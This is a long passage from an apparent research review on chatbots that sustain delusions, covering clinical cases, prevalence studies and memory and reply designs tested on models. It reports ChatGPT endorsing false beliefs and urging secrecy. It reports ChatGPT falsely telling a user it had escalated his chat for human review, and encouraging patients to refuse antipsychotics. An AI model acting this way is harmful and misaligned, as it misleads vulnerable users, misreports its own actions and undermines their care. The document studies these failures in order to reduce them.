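When Claude did risk distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright fabrication. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. In one group of conversations, users began by suspecting surveillance or persecution, and Claude treated coincidences and ordinary workplace events as proof. Most of the patterns that Sharma and colleagues identified escalated during the conversation. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate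 or severe potential more often than to others, which could encourage sycophancy if developers train on such ratings.

These are rates per conversation, because the researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next. If every conversation carried the same independent risk, someone who had 300 a year would have about a 20% chance of at least one severe case. If the cases are instead concentrated among a few people who return to the same belief, most users have almost no risk and those few have many severe conversations. The confirmation loop would produce this kind of concentration, but so would some people arriving with firm delusions.

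### Newer models and later reports

GPT-4o, an older model, produced 81% of the messages in the 19 logs for which the model is known, and GPT-5 produced 11.8%. For nine participants, the researchers could not identify the model. The rates of delusional content may therefore be a poor guide to current chatbots.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations. Each model read an excerpt up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. The researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-4o's new replies to the same messages. Delusional behaviour appeared in 50.3% of those replies, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's and 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so newer models are not always safer.

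The GPT-5.4 result also suggests that a model doesn't have to continue a delusional conversation just because earlier replies endorsed the delusion. But those replies came from another model, and adding 100 earlier messages still raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points. This is evidence about models rather than people, and the test used earlier messages from the same conversation, not stored notes.

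*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o. Its results differed between the chat and developer interfaces, so developers should test the product that people use.

More recent evidence about people comes from *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analysed 185 reports of harm. Coders judged that delusions were present in 102 of them, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. It may also have done so in some of the other 52, since nearly half of the 185 reports came from relatives, partners and others, who may never have seen the conversations.

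## Judging cause in clinical cases and patient records

Clinicians can find out things that chat logs leave out, such as how much a person had slept, what drugs they had taken and whether the belief lasted, but they can't rerun the episode without the chatbot. Augustin and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no reported case had established that using AI caused a delusion. Two months later, psychiatrists in Denmark published a case in which they believe using AI did cause one.

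That case is one of four that are detailed enough to examine closely. All four people used ChatGPT.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. During a sleepless night using ChatGPT, she became convinced that he had left a digital version of himself for her to find.

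*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took a large dose of magic mushrooms along with other drugs. He spent much of the next week discussing his "spiritual awakening" with ChatGPT, and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

The Danish patient, a man in his twenties, was finishing a master's thesis when he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He gradually came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market.

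In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. He soon came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of his transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

### What to ask of a case

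Five questions help to judge what a chatbot contributed:

1. What did the person believe beforehand, and had they ever been mentally ill?
2. Had they lost sleep, taken drugs or been under unusual strain?
3. What did the chatbot write, and has anyone read the whole transcript?
4. Was persistent memory on?
5. What happened to the belief when the person stopped using the chatbot, or started again?

| Person | Psychiatric history | Other possible causes | Persistent memory |
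|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. A | Depression, anxiety and ADHD, but no psychosis | A 36-hour sleep deficit and a prescribed stimulant | Unknown |
| Man in his thirties | None | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then about five hours' sleep in six nights | Unknown |
| Danish student | None, and none in his family | Thesis, serious illness in both parents, a dying relative and a foot injury | Unknown |
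| Allan Brooks | None reported | Harder to judge, because the main accounts come from journalists and Adler rather than clinicians | Unknown |

### Illness, sleep and drugs

The drugs taken by the man who used mushrooms, and his lack of sleep afterwards, were enough to explain a manic episode without any chatbot. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause. Ms. A's case also has many possible explanations, and a psychiatrist who wasn't involved in it told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

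The student's case is the best candidate for a delusion started by a chatbot. He drank some alcohol socially but took no other drugs, and his smartwatch showed he generally slept about eight hours a night. He uploaded the diary three months before he went into hospital, and his family first noticed a change in him about a month after the upload.

Even so, the family recalled that he was sleeping less than usual at that point, which could have been an early sign of mania. First episodes of mania often occur in people's twenties, and someone about to have one might well start writing to a chatbot at length. The student is sure he would never have fallen ill without ChatGPT. His psychiatrists agree, and their opinion deserves some weight because they knew him and had read the full log, but they acknowledge that they can't know what would have happened otherwise.

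A report of "no psychiatric history" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Pierre and colleagues point out that press reports may miss an undiagnosed disorder, a recent trauma, heavy caffeine use or a long-standing interest in the supernatural. A careful clinical interview might reveal any of these. Ms. A described herself as prone to "magical thinking".

### What the chatbot wrote

The transcripts leave little doubt that ChatGPT endorsed false beliefs in all four cases. It told the man who took mushrooms that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment", and it urged the student to keep his ideas from people who didn't understand him. Adler ran automated classifiers on some of Brooks's conversations. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that in one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than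 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

Some of the replies included sensible cautions. ChatGPT warned Ms. A that it could never replace her brother, but then told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It advised the man who took mushrooms to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. A reviewer who checked only for a warning would have approved both conversations.

What the user asked for also matters. Ms. A had encouraged ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy", so some of its replies may have been role-play that she took literally. Shah and Morrin found no such request in their patient's transcript, but he might have made one in another chat that they didn't see.

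Asking the chatbot to check itself did not help. When the man who took mushrooms asked whether its answers were correct, ChatGPT replied that they were "correct for your situation". After Brooks realised he had been misled, ChatGPT repeatedly told him it had referred the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do.

The transcripts also show chatbots interfering with treatment, a way of maintaining delusions that the theories of reasoning, reward and social influence leave out. Partly because of ChatGPT's advice, the man who took mushrooms refused the antipsychotic olanzapine at first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old, already diagnosed with psychosis, who talked for hours a day to a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. A chatbot could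 prolong a delusion this way without discussing it.

### Whether memory was on

None of the four accounts establishes whether persistent memory was on or whether a stored note influenced a reply. The student felt that ChatGPT knew him, but he had just given it 200 pages of his diary. From April 2025, ChatGPT could draw on paying users' past chats, so memory might have played a part in Brooks's case. When he reported his experience, OpenAI's support team sent him instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what memories it had stored. Adler cites this reply as an example of support missing the point, and it doesn't show that memory contributed to the episode.

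Brooks is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT caused his delusions and destroyed his reputation (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*). Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe seven lawsuits from November 2025 that accuse ChatGPT of causing psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide. These legal complaints are allegations and give only one side's account.

Memory does appear in the case of the 19-year-old, who agreed with his clinicians to disable it, delete his chat history and limit his use of the chatbot to brief, supervised tasks. His conviction weakened over about three months, but he was also receiving antipsychotic injections, weekly sessions about how chatbots work and support from an in-person group. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that his stability closely tracked his acceptance of the injections, so we can't tell from this case whether disabling memory helped.

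A clinician could learn more by asking to see the chatbot's memory settings and any saved notes before anyone deletes them, and by checking whether it brought up the delusion in a new chat before the patient did.

### When use stopped or resumed

Doctors investigating a drug's side effects check whether a symptom goes away when the patient stops taking the drug and comes back when the patient restarts it. Ms. A's case looks like a test of this kind. Her delusions cleared up in hospital, she went back to ChatGPT, and three months later she again believed she was in contact with her brother.

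But several other things had changed. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had just lost sleep on a flight. She had already been having long conversations with ChatGPT before the relapse. She was also using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose "largely without encouragement" from it. Her relapse is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's agreement sustains delusions, and gives some support to the rival explanation that her illness would have returned anyway. Old chats or stored notes might have helped bring back the idea about her brother, but so might her own memory of the first episode.

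The hospital wrote "no ChatGPT" into the care plan of the man who took mushrooms, and he improved over two weeks. He was also taking olanzapine, sleeping normally and no longer using drugs. He later refused the olanzapine and still recovered, which suggests he didn't need it by then. But time and abstinence could explain the rest of his recovery just as well as the ban on ChatGPT could.

The student's case is closer to the opposite test, because he kept talking to ChatGPT in hospital. It continued to confirm his beliefs while staff saw his delusions weaken. This improvement would count against the loop if it had been real, but he later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left on the fifth day and had known what to say to get out. Three weeks after discharge, outpatient staff found no delusions, although he never took the olanzapine he was prescribed. The timing would support the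 loop if he had stopped using ChatGPT in those three weeks and count against it if he had carried on, but his psychiatrists don't report whether he stopped.

Brooks escaped his false beliefs after about three weeks with help from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025). The man who took mushrooms also tried one of his old prompts in another model after he recovered, and it suggested that he speak to a doctor. ChatGPT may have been the worse model, but the other chatbots also started without the long conversation and without anything ChatGPT might have stored about the user. Asking ChatGPT the same question in a new chat, once with memory on and once with it off, would separate these explanations.

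### Three attempts at counting cases

Three sets of figures give some idea of how common such cases are. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Researchers in Aarhus, Denmark, searched the notes of everyone who had contact with a regional psychiatric service between September 2022 and June 2025. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, similarly searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

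| Where | Who counted as a case | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | All users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| Aarhus | 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, including 11 with delusions | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 0.07%, or 0.02% for delusions |
| Vanderbilt | 28 patients whose chatbot use worsened their psychosis | 215,712 patients receiving mental health care | 0.013% |

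The two 0.07% figures match by coincidence. One is the share of users who seem unwell, and the other is the share of patients whom a chatbot may have harmed in any way, including by encouraging an eating disorder. Sharma and colleagues' figure of 0.076% is the share of conversations with severe reality distortion.

OpenAI's figure is useful mainly for showing scale. With 800 million weekly users, it comes to about 560,000 people a week, so even a small effect of chatbots on delusions could matter. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 3 in every 1,000 people worldwide, more than four times the share OpenAI found, so all 560,000 could have been ill before they used ChatGPT. The estimate also comes from OpenAI's own automated analysis, which nobody outside the company has reviewed. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies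 are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them.

The Aarhus figure is probably too low because clinicians did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and the researchers searched only for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and variant spellings. Mentions became more frequent over time, but Aarhus University's *New research* attributes part of the increase to growing awareness among staff. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as for company or to learn about their condition, so a mention of a chatbot in a patient's notes is not necessarily a warning sign.

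### What the first-episode figure means

At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with only 3 of 17 patients with psychosis who used chatbots without apparent harm. The same records count against the conclusion that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, because most of the first-episode patients had already been treated for psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient psychiatric treatment and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. Even if all four patients without outpatient treatment were first-episode cases, the other 13 first-episode patients had received it.

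With only 28 patients, the true share could also plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, rather than 61%. Doctors may ask more questions when someone arrives with psychosis for the first time, and so hear about chatbots more often. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, but testing it would require a study that asks every patient the same questions.

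They also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but acknowledge that their study can't show the model was responsible. More than half of the study period fell after that date, and chatbots were becoming more popular throughout. Their suggestion that the 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figure is hard to accept, because the first is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of users in a single week.

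To find out whether chatbots raise the risk of psychosis, researchers would have to compare earlier chatbot use between people who developed psychosis and similar people who didn't. Neither study of patient records made that comparison or reported whether the chatbot's memory was on.

### Four roles for a chatbot

Flathers and colleagues distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis, and Augustin and colleagues summarise this classification. Bergson and colleagues assigned the Vanderbilt cases to these roles, except for one case that fitted none of them.

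| Role | What the chatbot does | Vanderbilt cases |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in someone who was healthy | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story together with the user | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |

The roles can overlap. ChatGPT was a coauthor in the student's case because it helped work out the details of the resistance movement, and if his psychiatrists are right, it was also a catalyst. In Ms. A's second episode, it was the object of a delusion, since she believed it was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. Bergson and colleagues gave each case one role, and they may have found no coauthors because they relied on doctors' notes. A doctor might note that a chatbot agreed with a patient, but is less likely to note who came up with which part of the story.

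None of the roles describes a chatbot that keeps a delusion going without making it worse, which is a more serious gap for anyone interested in how delusions persist. The Vanderbilt study has the same gap because it counted only chatbot use that worsened psychosis.

### Whether theories of delusion fit healthy people

Two-factor theory assumes a weakened ability to evaluate beliefs, and the predictive-coding account assumes a fault in how the brain weighs evidence. Augustin and colleagues think theories based on psychotic illness are most relevant when the chatbot is an amplifier. For people who were healthy beforehand, they suggest conspiracy beliefs and cults as better comparisons, in which people gradually adopt strange ideas because nobody around them disagrees.

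Brooks fits this second description well. He gave up his belief with the help of a second opinion, as we would expect if his judgement was sound and his evidence was bad. The naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model is in the same situation, reasoning correctly but trusting a flattering chatbot. Because Brooks changed his mind in response to contrary evidence, his belief may never have been a delusion under the DSM-5 definition.

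The student is harder to classify. He had no psychiatric history, but by the time he reached hospital he was clearly ill. He was manic, agitated and convinced that politicians were sending him messages through the media. Someone can be healthy when a conversation begins and ill a few weeks later. Theories about healthy people might then explain how he came to take the chatbot seriously, and clinical theories might explain why he couldn't let go of the idea. Designers therefore can't assume that clinical theories are irrelevant to users with no psychiatric history.

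Nobody has tested two-factor theory's prediction that chatbot memory does most harm to people who are poor at evaluating beliefs. Hospital records are poorly suited to testing it because they omit people who recover without seeing a doctor.

### Old media and chatbots that answer back

Psychiatrists have often seen delusions about new technology. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that patients have believed that radio, television and websites were sending them personal messages. On this view, chatbots shape what a delusion is about but don't cause it. Someone who would once have believed her dead brother was speaking to her through the radio now believes he is speaking through ChatGPT, and without the chatbot she would still have a delusion about something else. Pierre and colleagues add that some of the recent alarm could be a moral panic.

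Carlbring and Andersson largely accept the usual reply that a radio can't respond to its listener. ChatGPT suggested ways for the man who took mushrooms to brand his revelations, and it connected the student's thoughts to events in the news. Augustin and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that delusions may be shifting from ones about technology to ones that people build with it.

The Vanderbilt records contain both kinds of case. Chatbot use worsened psychosis in 28 patients, and another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use, which is the older pattern. The second group was older, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 27.5, and only 8 were having a first episode. The difference suggests that chatbot use does more than give the same kind of patient a new theme for delusions, although the grouping depended on what doctors happened to write down.

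Friends, cults and internet forums can also answer back and encourage a delusion. But a chatbot is available all night and keeps replying however often the user raises the subject, and one with persistent memory can bring it up again weeks later. If these differences help sustain delusions, then delusions should last longer in patients who discuss them with a chatbot than in similar patients whose delusions feature a chatbot but who don't discuss them with one. Researchers could start to test this by following up the two Vanderbilt groups, but they would also need to record treatment, continued chatbot use and memory settings.

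## Changing what the memory stores and returns

None of the clinical cases shows what a chatbot's memory contributed, but in tests on models, stored notes usually made the model more likely to agree with the user. Designers can change what the system stores and what it retrieves, and theories of why delusions last suggest different ways to do this. The theories don't cover stored notes, so their implications for memory are all inferences. Researchers have tested versions of some of these changes, but only on models.

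### What each theory recommends

| Theory | What to store | What to bring back later |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theories | How unsure she was, and what evidence she had | Old evidence, clearly marked as old |
| Reasoning-bias theories | The friend's explanation, beside the suspicion | Both together |
| Two-factor theory | Results of outside checks, such as the access logs | The result, whenever she raises the suspicion |
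| Reconsolidation | The suspicion, if anything else depends on it | Nothing about it unless she raises it first |
| Safety behaviours | Tests she agreed to try, and what happened | The outcome of the test, not the precaution |

In Bayesian theories, a memory system can do harm by causing a user to count the same evidence several times. Suppose the restaurant remark is 1.5 times as likely if the colleagues are snooping as if they aren't. Hearing it should raise the user's confidence that they are snooping from 50% to 60%. If the chatbot cites the remark in five later conversations and she treats each mention as new evidence, her confidence reaches 92%, even though she has learned nothing new. A date on the stored note would let the chatbot make clear that each mention refers to the same incident.

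Two-factor theory and reconsolidation seem to conflict. Two-factor theory suggests that the chatbot should keep repeating the evidence against the belief, while reconsolidation suggests that it shouldn't mention the belief at all unless the reminder also disproves it. A system could satisfy both by storing the access logs and using them only when she brings up the snooping. Retrieving notes by similarity of meaning won't do this by itself, because a question about a colleague's curt email can also retrieve a note about colleagues.

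Instead of recording a safety behaviour, such as her habit of leaving place names out of her messages, the system could record a test. She agrees to name places normally for two weeks, predicts how often her colleagues will mention them, and reports back. The system should record her prediction before the test begins, so that she can't reinterpret the result afterwards.

### One note, rewritten

As a bare fact, the note from Monday evening reads "Colleagues read her private messages". A version that follows most of these recommendations would look like this:

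| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Colleagues may be reading her private messages |
| Source | Her own suspicion, after two colleagues mentioned a restaurant |
| Date | Monday 2 March |
| Certainty | She was unsure, and nobody has checked |
| Correction | On Tuesday 3 March, her friend admitted telling one of the colleagues about the restaurant. She doubts this |

Hedging a stored claim with a word like "may" probably matters more than recording its source. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested five models that decided who could have access to a computer system. Their memory falsely listed an employee as an administrator. When the note stated this flatly, all five wrongly granted access 81% of the time. Attributing the claim to a user made almost no difference for four of the five. Adding "probably" reduced the rate to zero for two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for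 the other three. Adding "reportedly" hardly helped, since four of the five models treated it the same as a flat statement.

Kwon also told the extraction model to preserve the user's doubt. Wrong approvals after hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements the user had good reason to be confident about. Adding an "unverified" tag to a statement stored without the doubt was much less reliable. The experiment concerned access rights rather than anyone's suspicions, but the change is easy to make because it only alters the extraction instructions.

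The doubt also has to remain when the system later shortens its notes to save space. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with 60 claims, each written with its source and certainty either in labelled fields or in a bracketed aside. A model then had to condense eight notes into either 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. The difference was almost the same when Kwon repeated the test on Haiku with 60 new claims. Plain sentences preserved the doubt about as well as labels did. Making the note longer without making the doubt clearer didn't help.

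Even with labels, Haiku lost the doubt or the entire claim about 70% of the time under very tight length limits. When the model had more room, the format made little difference. A designer might therefore gain more by allowing longer notes than by formatting them better.

The labels worked worst when sources disagreed, as they do in the rewritten note. Three of the six claims with the worst results had conflicting sources, and the labels probably did poorly on these because the format had room for only one source. The separate field for corrections might solve this, but Kwon did not test a format with room for a second source.

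Putting the correction in a separate note could be worse. When Xiang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with Mem0 on preferences that users had changed, the model answered correctly 53% of the time when it received only the updated note, but 26% when it also received the old one. Keeping the belief and the correction in a single note would at least prevent retrieval from returning one without the other. Testing would be needed to show whether a model would then use the correction.

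### Saving the assistant's side of the conversation

The friend's explanation might come from the chatbot rather than the friend, and extraction often discards what the chatbot wrote. Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0, the system whose notes had misled models most consistently in MIST:

1. A warning, placed after the notes, that they might contain opinions or misconceptions and were not evidence for any answer.
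2. Including the assistant's messages in extraction, by relabelling them as the user's so that Mem0 would process them.
3. Replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides, written by GPT-5.2 and about a fifth as long as the conversation.

They also checked whether each remedy damaged recall, using 1,986 multiple-choice questions about ten very long dialogues.

| Version | Switches to the user's error, moral | Switches, science | Recall questions answered correctly |
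|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary removed more than two thirds of the answer switches on moral questions without harming recall. In the conversation about smoking and diet, the summary recorded both the user's claim and the assistant's reply that smoking habits often differ between dietary groups. The model then kept its correct answer. The warning was the only remedy that lowered the recall score, by one point.

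Bensal and colleagues don't recommend using their versions of the second and third remedies in products. Relabelling the assistant's messages made Mem0 attribute the assistant's corrections to the user. One note recorded that a user thought it better to break up by text but also believed that breakups should happen in person, although the second view was the assistant's. For our user, Mem0 might wrongly record that she both suspects her colleagues and thinks the friend is the more likely explanation. Bensal and colleagues suggest instructing the extraction step to keep the two speakers separate, but have not tested this.

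Nothing updates the summaries, so someone who talks to a chatbot for a year would accumulate dozens, some of which would contradict each other. The summaries also led to about twice as many switches on moral questions as the full conversation did.

For the confirmation loop, a more serious limitation is that the assistant in these conversations had politely corrected the user. If the chatbot had agreed with her on Monday evening, a summary of both sides would preserve that agreement too. On a Bayesian view, she might then count the chatbot's old opinion as further evidence. A safer summary would include any reasons and facts the assistant gave, but leave out agreement that came without them. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would depend on one model detecting when another had merely agreed.

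### Warnings, filters and outside evidence

Telling a model to use memory only when appropriate has mixed results. When Xiang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash this instruction, its accuracy on questions where memory conflicted with verified evidence rose by 31.6 points with the full conversation and 9.8 points with the memory system A-Mem. But accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have used the person's preferences. Averaged over all the tasks, the three memory systems tested did slightly worse with the instruction.

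Asking the model "Are you sure?" was worse still, lowering average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, so a user who checks a suspicious reply this way may get a less accurate answer.

A filter can keep notes from reaching the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried one that scored how similar each note was in meaning to the user's question and dropped notes that scored below a threshold. They also tried having a second model choose the notes.

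| Filter | Sycophancy failures | Failures to use helpful notes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, no threshold | 88% | 20% |
| Similarity, strict threshold | 14% | 97% |
| Chosen by a second model | Almost unchanged | Rose from 19% to 27% |

The strict threshold reduced sycophancy mainly by leaving almost no memory to use. The second model's choices may have had so little effect because a false belief is often relevant to the question. For example, a note about snooping colleagues is relevant to an email from one of them, so a relevance filter will tend to let it through.

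Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method that examined a model's failures and then revised its instructions. The revised instructions told the model to sort notes by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as fact. They reduced failures and kept more of the useful memory than an instruction to ignore notes by default.

The same note can be appropriate in one part of a reply and misleading in another. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who is a cardiologist. A chatbot should use that fact to choose how technical its explanation is, but not to favour the treatment the user prefers over the one that suits the patient. When they tested models with notes that were all accurate and relevant, accuracy fell from 96.0% without the notes to 77.3% with them. The percentages fit a sample as small as 75 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain,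 but every answer that went from right to wrong followed the note.

MemAdapter, the remedy Ning and colleagues propose, has the model work out in advance when each note could mislead, set limits on its use for the current question, and check the answer against those limits. With this approach, the note about snooping could justify a gentle tone in a reply about the email, but not the conclusion that the email is hostile. They report improvements on three benchmarks, including MemSyco-Bench and PersistBench. The extra steps would probably make replies slower and more expensive.

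The access experiment gives some support to two-factor theory's recommendation to store the results of outside checks. When Kwon told models not to trust the note about Alice, they stopped granting access wrongly, but they also refused to decide when the note was correct. When they could also consult a staff directory, the three models tested made the right decision every time. However, the directory was always accurate, and few private suspicions can be checked against such a reliable source. Our user could consult the access logs in the same way, but no similar record would show whether her colleagues dislike her.

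### Forgetting and editing

A system can also avoid the problem by saving less. Mao and colleagues gave MiniMax-M3 a strong instruction not to save the user's dubious claim. Saving fell by about two fifths, and reliance on the claim in later answers fell from 35.3% to 29.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 29.9% in OpenClaw. Both final rates were about the same as in runs where the agent had saved nothing. A milder warning made little difference.

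Once a note exists, changing it works better than retracting the claim in conversation. Mao and colleagues compared three corrections, each lasting two turns:

| Correction | Later reliance on the claim, Hermes-Agent | Later reliance, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks for the note to be corrected or deleted | 30.3% | 31.6% |
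| Agent must treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

In MIST, by contrast, most of the harm disappeared when the user accepted the correction. The timing may explain the difference, since that user changed her mind before the system wrote its notes. If our user drops her suspicion on Tuesday, she should edit Monday's note, not just tell the chatbot she was wrong. She should also check that the note has changed, because about three quarters of the saved claims were still there after two turns of asking the agents to fix their notes.

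Expiry dates would help when a note becomes outdated and nobody tells the chatbot. In a further test by Kwon, Mem0 and another system, LangMem, updated Alice's rank correctly when the conversation mentioned that she had lost it. When the conversation didn't mention it, both kept the old rank, and the agent wrongly granted access in 69% to 75% of cases. But expiry dates would do little against a fixed belief. If each mention resets the clock, the note of a suspicion that the user brings up every week will never expire, while the note of her friend's explanation, which she doesn't bring up, will. A better rule might be to let suspicions expire sooner than the results of checks.

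Deletion has the same drawback, because erasing everything erases the corrections too. It also removes evidence that a clinician might need to work out what happened. A user who is sure of her belief may delete the friend's explanation and keep the suspicion, as we would expect from the bias against disconfirming evidence.

Some of these controls already exist. ChatGPT users can read a summary of what it remembers, and Gemini users can open a Temporary Chat or regenerate a reply without personalisation to get a quick second opinion on a suspicious answer. A chat that isn't saved may still use existing memories, so it is worth checking that a temporary chat ignores them before using it for this purpose.

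All these controls depend on the user suspecting that something is wrong, which is unlikely if she is sure of her belief. A designer could make the choice for her, for example by having the system leave out old suspicions whenever she asks what another person meant. This would follow from reconsolidation theory, but it would also leave out the friend's explanation unless the system made an exception for corrections.

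### Warning signs and privacy

Memory could also help a chatbot notice a problem that no single conversation reveals. Our user might mention her colleagues once in the first week and every night by the sixth week, and start to lose sleep and avoid the office. A chatbot that sees only her latest message, or forgets everything after a week, would miss the change.

The companies' accounts of their memory features give little sign of this use. None of OpenAI's criteria for grading ChatGPT's memory would give credit for noticing that a user has become more frightened, and Google's description of what Gemini learns doesn't mention it either. Either company could have a separate safety system that detects this, so these accounts are weak evidence of what they do in practice.

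A note such as "increasingly paranoid about colleagues" would be sensitive health information, and it might be wrong. It could also influence replies where it doesn't belong, such as help with a job application. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether notes about one part of life affected answers about another, failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Finding out that a chatbot has been recording signs of paranoia could also easily make someone who already fears surveillance worse.

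Keeping health out of memory, as Anthropic does by default for Claude, reduces this risk but could also exclude the note that she has stopped sleeping. One compromise would be to store dates and counts instead of a diagnosis, keep them where the model can't quote them, delete them after a few months, and ask the user's permission first. But she can't give permission for her colleagues, and the rewritten note still records an accusation against them, which is a reason to leave out their names.

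### Checking whether a fix works

A fix should make the model agree with fewer errors without losing useful memories or corrections. Measuring only agreement with errors can be misleading, as the strict filter showed. In another example, from Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-4o let notes from one part of life distort its answers about another in only 13% of cases. But it also failed to use helpful notes in 53%, so the low distortion rate may partly reflect a failure to use memory at all.

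The test should compare the old and new versions on the same questions:

1. For errors, include questions with no checkable answer, since notes did the most harm there. Include conversations in which the original assistant agreed with the user as well as ones in which it corrected her.
2. For recall, use questions that the model can answer only from its notes. PersistBench has 100 of these, and most require combining several notes. Some notes should contain true beliefs that the model would otherwise get wrong, because a fix that makes it ignore everything the user believes would also discard her good information.
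3. For corrections, read the stored notes to see whether the doubt and the friend's explanation survived, then check whether the model uses them. Repeat this after the system has compressed its notes, and after the user has restated the old belief.

In a test of only 100 questions, a drop from 80 correct answers to 73 could easily be due to chance, so the test may miss a real loss of recall.

Even a fix that passes may not change what users believe. To find out, researchers could add a fifth group to the trial of agreement and memory and give it an agreeable chatbot whose notes keep the doubt and the corrections. If those users ended up as convinced as users of an agreeable chatbot with ordinary notes, better notes alone would not be enough.

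## Changing how the assistant replies to a false belief

Even with accurate notes, a chatbot can still tell the user that her colleagues are snooping. Developers can change its replies by training the model differently or adding instructions to its prompt. Most theories of why delusions last imply something about what a good reply would contain, and therapists have tried several of these ideas with patients. The therapy trials measure people's beliefs, but the patients talk to trained therapists rather than chatbots. Tests of chatbots measure the replies, mostly with simulated users.

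### Slowing down and weighing evidence

Reasoning-bias theories suggest that a chatbot should help the user notice how quickly she reached her conclusion. Metacognitive training teaches this to patients, often in groups and with neutral material. For example, patients watch a drawing appear bit by bit and guess what it shows, and their early guesses are often wrong. In 2022, Penney and colleagues pooled 40 studies of the training, some of which did not randomly assign patients. The training reduced delusions by 0.69 standard deviations but reasoning biases by only 0.16, so it seems to help, but perhaps not mainly by correcting the biases.

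SlowMo combines eight therapy sessions with a phone app that shows worries as spinning bubbles, which the patient learns to slow down. Garety and colleagues tested it on 361 people with paranoia in a trial published in 2021. After 12 weeks, those who received it were 0.30 standard deviations less paranoid than those who had only their usual care. At 24 weeks, the trial's main point of comparison, the difference had shrunk to 0.20 and could have been due to chance.

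Both therapies favour asking questions over telling the person whether a belief is true. A chatbot could ask the user what else might explain a curt email, and Bayesian theories suggest that it should also say how weak the email is as evidence. If a colleague who snoops is 1.1 times as likely to send a curt email as one who doesn't, the email should raise a 60% suspicion of snooping only to 62%. The chatbot will usually have to volunteer this because, as Augustin and colleagues note, people often ask chatbots to validate a belief but rarely to test it.

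### Testing what she fears

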